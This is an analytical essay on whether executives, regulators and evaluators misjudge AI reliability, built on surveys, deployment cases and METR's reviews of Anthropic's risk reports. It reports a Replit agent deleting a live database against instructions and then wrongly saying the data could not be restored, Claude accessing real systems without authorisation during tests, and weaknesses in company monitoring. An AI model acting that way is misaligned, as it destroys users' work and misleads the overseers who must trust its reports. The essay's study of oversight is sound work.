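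Executives also seem to have better tools. In a later edition of Section's *AI Proficiency Report*, senior executives were more than twice as likely as non-managers to say that their organisation had given them tools that can run agents, and five times as likely to have had training in agents. An executive with the newest agent and a day of training may well save eight hours a week while a clerk with a basic chatbot saves one, in which case the clerk, rather than the executive, would be misjudging what current AI can do.

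Differences in use explain some of the gap in time saved. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* reports that 40 percent of the non-managers in Section's survey said AI saved them no time, and Section says that 26 percent of the workforce don't use AI for work. Non-users save no time however good the tools are. But non-use can't explain the whole gap, because even among employees who used AI, 68 percent saved four hours or less, according to EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*.

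Another possibility is that executives gain more from AI and fear it less, since they have little reason to expect it to replace them. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told Platformer that workers see an unclear benefit and a clear threat to their jobs, and that it wouldn't be surprising if productivity gains followed from the difference in enthusiasm. In Charter's survey, 85 percent of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation, compared with 56 percent of workers. But a worker could be pessimistic because they expect AI to be excellent and to take their job.

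Lack of fear could also explain why executives use AI less cautiously than workers without having a higher opinion of it. Executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to say they use AI output they doubt, which Elliott attributes to their being less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. An executive who uses an answer despite doubting it hasn't overestimated the AI's accuracy. Executives were also more likely to say they always or usually check AI output before using it (81 percent, against 71 percent of workers). These reports may be accurate, but what managers said in Wiles and colleagues' experiment was a poor guide to how carefully they would check.

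Executives may also save time by creating work for their employees. Platformer mentions a study by the software company Workday in which reviewing and correcting AI-generated content took up much of the time employees said they had saved. Suppose the airline's executive uses AI to write a new refunds policy in one hour instead of five, then sends it to an employee who spends six hours correcting it. The executive saves four hours, but the airline loses two overall. Both people would answer a survey about their own time truthfully, but only the employee has seen the mistakes in the policy.

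Charter's survey doesn't clearly support the idea that trust in AI rises steadily with distance from the work. Managers are nearer the work than executives, yet 34.8 percent of them trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 32.8 percent of executives. That difference is too small to be evidence of a certainty trough, because the survey included only 503 executives and the margin of error on their figure alone is about four points. The clear divide is between people who manage others and people who don't.

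This suggests that the number of layers between a person and the task matters less than something managers and executives share, such as the type of work, the tools or the authority to pass problems to others. But a manager may be further from the AI's output than their job title suggests. The head of the airline's refunds desk sits near the employee but still knows the agent mainly through the employee's weekly figures.

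A lack of general AI use is also a weak explanation for the gaps. In *Firm Data on AI*, American executives used AI for about 1.7 hours a week and American employees for about 1.8. The comparison is rough because the employees were asked more specifically about their use of generative AI in the previous week. Still, if the two groups use AI about equally, executives who overrate it are more likely to lack the expertise to spot its errors, or access to unselected results, than experience using AI. These figures don't show which systems executives used, however, so an executive could spend all 1.7 hours on a chatbot and never use the refunds agent.

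### What engineers said about their leaders

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, the interviewees thought many senior leaders had inflated expectations of AI, encouraged by sales presentations. Leaders expected projects to take weeks when they needed months or longer, so teams often delivered them half finished. One engineer described being told to use AI on data that a few if-then rules could have handled.

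The complaint about sales presentations fits the arithmetic of demonstrations. But most of the engineers' complaints were about how long a project takes and whether AI suits the problem. Leaders could be badly wrong about both and still have a fair idea of how often a finished system fails. The interviews are also about an earlier kind of AI project, in which a company usually had to collect its own data and train its own model, whereas an executive in 2026 can buy a capable agent and start testing it the same day.

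RAND heard only from practitioners, and Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of them were engineers without managerial roles, so the results may put too much blame on leaders. In one of RAND's examples, business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They need the price with the best profit margin, but the data scientists build an algorithm that finds the price that sells the most items. An engineer might blame the leaders for never explaining the goal, while the leaders might say the engineers never asked. RAND notes that technical teams often lack the business context, which an executive is more likely to have.

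An executive who sees only a headline about the report can also become too pessimistic about AI projects. RAND wrote that more than 80 percent of them fail "by some estimates", a figure that did not come from its interviews. *AI Apocalypse*, an article about the report, left out "by some estimates" in its headline, which stated that 80 percent of projects "crash and burn" and gave RAND as the source.

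### A survey that could show who is right

Suppose executives estimate on average that the airline's agent gets 5 percent of refunds wrong, and employees estimate 25 percent. The executives are closer if the true rate is 10 percent, but the employees are closer if it is 20 percent. The surveys above can't show which group is more accurate because they didn't measure what people disagreed about. METR's survey of technical workers had the same weakness.

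A better survey would start with the agents' logs. In each of perhaps a hundred organisations, researchers could draw 400 finished cases at random, including ones the agent reported as successes. Two people who know the rules would check each case without seeing the agent's own report. If the failure rate is around 10 percent, the researchers could estimate it to within about three percentage points from 400 cases. They could also add some cases with known errors to see how many the checkers miss.

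Researchers would ask the executives who approved the AI agent, the managers and the employees who work with it how many of 100 cases drawn at random from last month the agent got wrong. Everyone would need the same written definition of an error, including whether a missing identity check counts as one. People should answer in private and earn a small payment for accuracy, so that they have less reason to give a convenient figure. They should also give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. If executives' ranges were narrower but missed the true rate more often, distance would be making them too certain, whether they guessed too high or too low.

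The researchers could subtract the measured failure rate from each person's estimate. The average error would show whether a group is too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the average size of the errors, ignoring sign, would show how far off its members typically are. If distance only adds noise, executives' errors would be larger but would roughly cancel out, provided the survey included enough unreliable agents that people could underestimate failure rates as well as overestimate them.

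The study would also need to separate distance from other explanations. Each person could report how much they use the agent, whether they have seen unselected cases and what they stand to gain from its success, and take a short test on the rules. Everyone could also estimate the error rate of human staff on the same work, which would show whether executives are optimistic in general. The researchers could also randomly assign half of the executives to read fifty randomly chosen cases that had already been checked before they answer. With a 10 percent failure rate, those fifty would usually contain between two and eight failures, so some executives would still get a misleading impression. But if the group that read the cases gave estimates noticeably closer to the measured rate, lack of access to such cases would explain at least part of the other executives' error.

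## Deployment decisions and what followed

Some organisations have publicly decided whether to rely on an AI system, and journalists, unions and regulators have recorded part of what the leaders knew at the time and what happened afterwards. Unlike survey answers, these decisions had real consequences. But the records rarely include a measured failure rate, and a leader who reverses a decision may have been wrong about something other than the AI.

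### Klarna and the work of 700 people

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models. In its first month the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, according to CX Dive. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the assistant resolved requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

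These figures came from real customers, so they are much better evidence than a demonstration. But the assistant may have handled mostly simple requests, which would make comparing the times misleading. Suppose a human agent needs five minutes for a simple request and 23 for a complicated one, and two-thirds of requests are simple. The human average is then 11 minutes, but an assistant that takes two minutes on simple requests saves three minutes on each, not nine. An average satisfaction score can also hide a small group of customers whose complicated problems were never solved.

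Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, drew conclusions about AI that went well beyond customer service. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 the company had stopped hiring and its headcount had fallen 22 percent to 3,500, mostly through attrition. That month Siemiatkowski had an AI-generated copy of himself present the company's results. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, he took this as proof that AI could eventually do every job. Presenting prepared results is a narrow task, and success at it is little evidence that AI can settle a disputed payment.

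In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had gone too far. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible shifts.

Klarna kept using the assistant, however. Several thousand human agents had worked for Klarna throughout, heise online notes, and one aim of the new scheme was to replace outsourced staff. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. If that figure is right, the assistant does more work now than when Siemiatkowski first praised it.

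It's hard to say how much distance had to do with this. There seems to be no public record of what Klarna's customer-service staff thought in 2024, so we can't check whether they judged the assistant better than its chief executive did. His own explanation concerns priorities, and an executive can know how often an assistant disappoints customers, decide that the savings are worth it, and later change their mind. Klarna also had a reason to make its use of AI sound impressive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025.

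### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said calls were rising and that the bank had to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports.

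Both claims could be true. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them, the staff would answer 2,000 fewer calls than they would without the bot, but still 1,000 more than before. A manager who saw only the bot's figure would think the bank needed fewer people, while anyone working overtime on the phones would know that it didn't.

The bank's own figure also seems too small to justify the cuts, and an executive could have worked this out without visiting the call centre. Dividing 2,000 calls a week among 45 people gives about 44 calls each. If each person spends 30 hours a week on calls, the average call would have to last about 40 minutes. With six-minute calls, the bot would have saved the work of about seven people. The bank may have expected other savings, since a bot can also shorten calls by collecting details before a person answers.

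The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. A spokesperson told HRD that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The bank apologised and let the 45 people choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving.

This case is the best evidence among the corporate cases here that staff knew something important that the decision-makers didn't know or ignored. But what the staff knew about was the workload, and neither side published how often the bot gave wrong answers. The bot could have been highly reliable on the calls it took and still failed to replace 45 people.

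The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, gave a different explanation, telling The Nightly that the bank had used AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs (*Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). If she is right, the executives may not have misjudged the bot, and a better report on call volumes wouldn't have changed their plan. The union had an interest in describing the dispute that way. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* also reports the union's view that weeks of pressure from workers produced the reversal. If so, the bank might have kept its original assessment if nobody had challenged it.

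### New York keeps its chatbot online

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to help small businesses with local rules. In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY showed that some of its answers encouraged people to break the law. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot gave landlords advice on discriminating against tenants with housing vouchers and falsely told business owners they could keep part of their workers' tips.

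Officials had known about some concerns before the launch. THE CITY (2024) quotes a recording of someone who had worked with the responsible commissioner and his team and recalled that the question in every conversation was "How do we get to yes?" The team wanted to work through the concerns without slowing the project down.

The city left the chatbot online after the story appeared (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. Readers who asked the chatbot their own questions about work and housing still got bad answers.

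A lack of unselected results might help explain the chatbot's launch, but it's a poor explanation for keeping it online. Adams knew about the failures by then and apparently thought tolerating them was worth it to improve the system. He couldn't tell from the journalists' examples how common wrong answers were, because the reporters had looked for them. He could have found out by having city lawyers check a random sample of answers, and taken the chatbot offline in the meantime.

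His argument about real-world use also has a serious weakness, because use improves a chatbot only if somebody notices the wrong answers and corrects them. A café owner who asks whether she may keep some of the tips doesn't know the law, so she can't report a wrong answer. She is like the participants who talked to a consistently wrong assistant without learning the right answers. The warning doesn't help her much either, since anyone able to check the answer against the law would have little need for the chatbot.

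In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the chatbot, and VICE reports that it has been discontinued. Mamdani was looking for savings, and in The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) he put its cost at around half a million dollars, so his decision is not clear evidence that a better-informed leader judged the chatbot's reliability differently. The chatbot was also a small part of MyCity, a digital overhaul that had cost the city $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found the whole project poorly managed, so bad management may explain what happened as much as any belief about AI does.

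### Nine days with Replit's agent

Daily contact with an agent doesn't prevent bad decisions either. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than a week building an application with Replit's AI agent and wrote about it publicly as he went. He found it addictive at first, but then he saw the agent invent data and make changes he hadn't asked for. On about the ninth day, by his account, it deleted his live database of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

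Lemkin had used the agent extensively himself and seen its unselected results, including its failures. He knew it was unreliable, yet it could still delete his records. He may have lacked the third kind of closeness, expertise, since he wasn't a professional programmer. An experienced engineer would probably have kept any agent away from the live database, however well it had behaved.

A week is also too short to reveal a rare accident. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of doing something destructive on any given day, a user has about a 66 percent chance of seeing nothing destructive in the first eight days. Lemkin's daily experience taught him a lot about common failures, such as invented data, but very little about how likely the agent was to delete everything.

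Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These measures limit the damage that distant executives and close users alike can cause by misjudging the agent, but they don't make anyone a better judge of it.

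### Robotaxis and the fire department

Leaders have also overruled practitioners and been right, or partly right. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had objected strongly. Her department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

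In October, after the commission's decision, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, however, expanded to several other cities. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and estimated that its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 percent, and a company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. Even so, keeping Waymo off the roads until the fire department was satisfied would probably have led to more serious injuries.

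The fire department's complaints described real events, but only those in which a car got in the way. Firefighters had no reason to record the thousands of trips on which nothing happened, and a log of obstructions can't show whether a car is more likely than a human driver to hit somebody. They were like the airline's employee who sees only the refunds that customers complain about. But the commission doesn't deserve much credit, because it approved a system that did well and one that failed in the same vote, so the outcome is little evidence that it could tell them apart.

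### How often leaders get it wrong

These cases can show how a misjudgment might arise. At Commonwealth Bank, for example, the people planning the cuts may have seen a single favourable number, while only the staff answering the phones saw the evidence against it. The cases can't show how common such misjudgments are, because reporters don't choose their stories at random. Suppose a thousand organisations deploy an AI system and 50 of the deployments fail. If one failure in five makes the news but only one success in 200 does, there will be about ten stories about failures and five about successes. Somebody who judged from the news would conclude that two deployments in three fail, when the true figure is one in 20.

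Organisations that turned down a good system are even harder to find. A bank that rejects a voice bot keeps its staff, and no union or newspaper has reason to ask how the bot would have performed.

Surveys avoid some of this selection. Fortune (2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one AI project in four delivered the return its backers had promised, which suggests that disappointment is common. But a project can miss its target because staff don't use the system or because there were no savings to be made. Like the complaints RAND collected from engineers, the survey result therefore doesn't show that leaders misjudged how often the system fails. A fairer count would start from a list of decisions to deploy or reject systems, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

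### Doctors and officials in Utah

In early 2026, doctors and officials in Utah disagreed about an AI system, and the officials have since published some results. That January, the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency that can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI, had seen company data on a different task, urgent care. The AI had matched doctors 99.2 percent of the time in 500 urgent-care cases, according to Medical Economics (2026).

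The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The AI would have to show consistent safety at this stage before it could issue renewals that a doctor checked soon afterwards, and show it again at that second stage before the checks became random.

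Results from the first five months appeared in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and thought 31 percent of the referrals were too cautious. These figures imply that the doctors agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. In about 6 percent, the AI recommended renewal but the doctor wanted more information, and in about 9 percent, the AI referred a case that the doctor thought it could have approved.

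So far the officials seem to have been right to continue. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But a doctor was approving everything, so the lack of incidents mainly shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together. The board was worried about the AI renewing prescriptions without that approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot hadn't reached that point after seven months, so the board may still prove right about the later stages.

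Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher agreement rate of 97 percent, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. If the second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned a few of them.

Agreement between an AI and a doctor is an imperfect measure of reliability. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but if two competent doctors differ on nearly one case in ten, the agreement rate could easily fail to reveal an AI that makes a dangerous mistake in one case in a hundred. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If it did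 not ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known that anything was missing. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, too, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Utah officials responded to the doctors' objections by setting up a joint working group with the board, removing one drug from Doctronic's list and asking for better records. Board members also took part in planning the state's next prescribing pilot.

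### What a hundred acne patients can show

That next pilot began on 5 October 2026 with the start-up Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the AI can prescribe only topical treatments. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

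Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says the second stage runs to the 500th prescription, while Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it would cover roughly another 500 patients. The difference hardly matters statistically. If there are no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 percent. With no errors in 500, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, and with none in 600, to 0.5 percent.

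The table shows how likely doctors are to find at least one bad prescription. The last column gives that likelihood if they recognise only half of the bad ones. That may be too pessimistic for acne, but the managers who reviewed documents in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did worse.

| True rate of bad prescriptions | Found in the first 100 | Found in the first 500 | Found in the first 500 if doctors miss half |
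|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The first stage should therefore expose an AI that is often wrong, and the second should expose one that is wrong in 1 percent of cases. Neither is likely to reveal an error that happens once in 10,000 prescriptions. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, because most mistakes would cause irritation or a few wasted weeks. The same tests would be much less reassuring for a drug that could kill somebody, so limiting the pilot to creams is arguably a more important safeguard than the hundred reviews.

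An overall error rate can also hide a problem with a particular group. If only ten of the first 100 patients have very dark skin and the AI treats all ten correctly, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 26 percent. The doctors could check for this by reviewing more of those patients' prescriptions, instead of moving everyone to the next stage together.

Fadul told KSL that Nolla had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases and described the pilot as "just a chance to do it live". A clean record on 10,000 cases would rule out error rates above 0.03 percent if the cases were like real patients and someone reliable had checked the answers. But real patients take photographs in bad light and forget to mention their other medicines, so the first hundred are valuable even though there are so few of them.

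To tie the AI's authority to its results, the state needs to count patients and also set how many errors would stop the AI from moving to the next stage. Neither KSL nor Sunil mentions an error limit. Suppose the AI could advance only if it made no more than two bad prescriptions in the first 100. An AI with a 1 percent error rate would pass about 92 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent error rate about 12 percent of the time. That rule would work fairly well for one company, but Utah's slides for the medical board mention about 40 new pilot proposals. If all 40 came from companies whose AI was wrong 5 percent of the time, about five would pass by luck.

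The weekly sample is the weakest part of the design and the part that lasts longest. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks 20 at random. If a software update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 percent, the doctor will still find no errors in about a third of weeks. It might take five weeks to be fairly sure something had changed, and by then about 250 patients would have bad prescriptions. Nolla also asks patients to check in every week, which could reveal some problems sooner, but not those that patients don't notice.

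TechTarget reports a related warning about Doctronic from Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford. Once people have accepted an AI system, she said, its vendor may be able to change it greatly without facing the same scrutiny again. The evidence from the first 500 patients is about the version that treated them. A state that wanted to keep a system's authority tied to its results would send a substantially changed version back to the first stage, even if that meant paying doctors to approve another hundred acne prescriptions.

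Mello also criticised the Doctronic agreement for being unclear about who is responsible when an error injures a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by its AI's prescriptions. This gives the company a financial reason to look for errors that the state's samples would miss.

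## What outside overseers are shown and what closer access reveals

Regulators, boards and the public seldom test an AI system themselves. They mostly judge it from documents written by its developer, who chooses what to include. To find out how much that choice matters, someone has to read both the published document and the material the developer held back. METR, the nonprofit that ran the productivity trials, did this in October 2026.

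The document was Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is an extreme question about reliability because the failures may be very rare but the worst would be disastrous. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

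Anthropic bases its argument on three main claims. The first is that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. The second is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour unnoticed. The third is that safeguards, including monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in some situations.

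Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

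This is why much of their case depends on the models' limited abilities. If the evidence can't rule out misalignment and the monitoring might miss it, those limits are the best remaining reason to expect no catastrophe.

Two people can agree that the risk is low today and still expect very different levels of risk from the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, able to cause one, and able to get past the safeguards. An optimist might put those chances at 1 percent, 10 percent and 10 percent, and a more cautious person at 10 percent, 0.2 percent and 50 percent. Both sets multiply to 1 in 10,000. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the optimist's estimate rises to 1 in 2,000 and the more cautious person's to 1 in 40. A board member who had read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know whether METR's view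 was closer to the optimist's or the more cautious person's.

So closer access changed the reasons for the overall verdict but not the verdict itself. However, the test was modest. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they were still reading Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. The withheld examples could also easily be worse than average, because a company has good security reasons to hide the details of its monitoring failures.

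Direct tests of AI companies' monitoring have also found weaknesses that a reader of the companies' published descriptions could not have found. According to METR's list of its publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring with a similar result. Because the testers were looking for weaknesses, their results don't show how often the monitoring misses ordinary misbehaviour.

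### Just under a factor of two

METR had much closer access for two pieces of work published on 5 November 2026, the assessment of Anthropic's research speed mentioned earlier and a review of the August Risk Report's claims about it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

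The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. This resembles the process Collins and Evans describe, in which doubts drop out as a finding travels away from the people who produced it. When a decision depends on a threshold, the difference between 1.97 and 2 can also determine the outcome, even though it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

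Outside review has also changed the documents themselves. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

However, readers of METR's November assessment saw less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and readers can't check METR's interpretation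 against it.

Insiders may also lack unselected results until an outsider asks for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a contractor's mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed these records in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

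Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves while preparing for METR's check. They had the expertise and the records all along, but they had sampled too narrowly and believed they had found every incident.

Anthropic gave lawmakers a more reassuring account of these events. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

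Developers' own documents can also contain unwelcome news that readers may overlook. The Next Web points out that most coverage of the August Risk Report led with the misalignment rating, although Anthropic had also disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. An official who read only the press coverage could easily have missed this. An adviser with time to read the whole report would have helped that official, but more disclosure would not have.

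### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

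OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining what AI systems do; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
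|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores and answers from Anthropic, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories set beforehand |
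| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Until recently, outsiders depended on the developer for nearly everything, as the September arrangement shows. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. The embedded team can presumably look for results that nobody chose to send.

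Giving up the veto matters because readers don't learn that a vetoed report existed. If a company can suppress bad reviews, the published ones are a favorable selection, like the best of ten recordings of a demonstration. Redactions are less of a problem if readers know about them. But Anthropic decides which material belongs to its sensitive categories, so the categories limit its redactions only if it interprets them fairly. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

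The four organisations in OpenAI's arrangement use different methods, so they may notice different faults. But a problem outside every assessor's agreed scope will go unexamined. Delays could also make findings less useful. METR published evaluations of two new Anthropic models within three weeks of each other in September, and at that pace a finding that comes out two months late may describe a model that many customers have already replaced.

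Access is not much use without expertise, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to EconoTimes. She added that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it.

### When the evaluator starts to agree

An overseer who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see things as they do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close from the start. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

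The last objection seems the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and an evaluator who knows this might soften a finding unintentionally. METR also receives free access to models and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. But it did the September evaluation without payment and has recently raised about $71 million in commitments, so it would probably survive losing one company's cooperation.

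Legal authority doesn't prevent the problem either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found that supervisors, some of them stationed at the banks, had been too deferential to the institutions they supervised. An embedded evaluator who stays for years could likewise end up among the committed users in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

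If METR's team arrives sceptical and agrees with Anthropic a year later, it will be hard to tell from outside whether good evidence or friendship changed the team's view. Its record so far is mildly reassuring, because in both October and November it was more critical of Anthropic's case after seeing private material than the public version gave reason to be. But it wrote the October review before the embedding began, and the November work came out only three weeks after the announcement.

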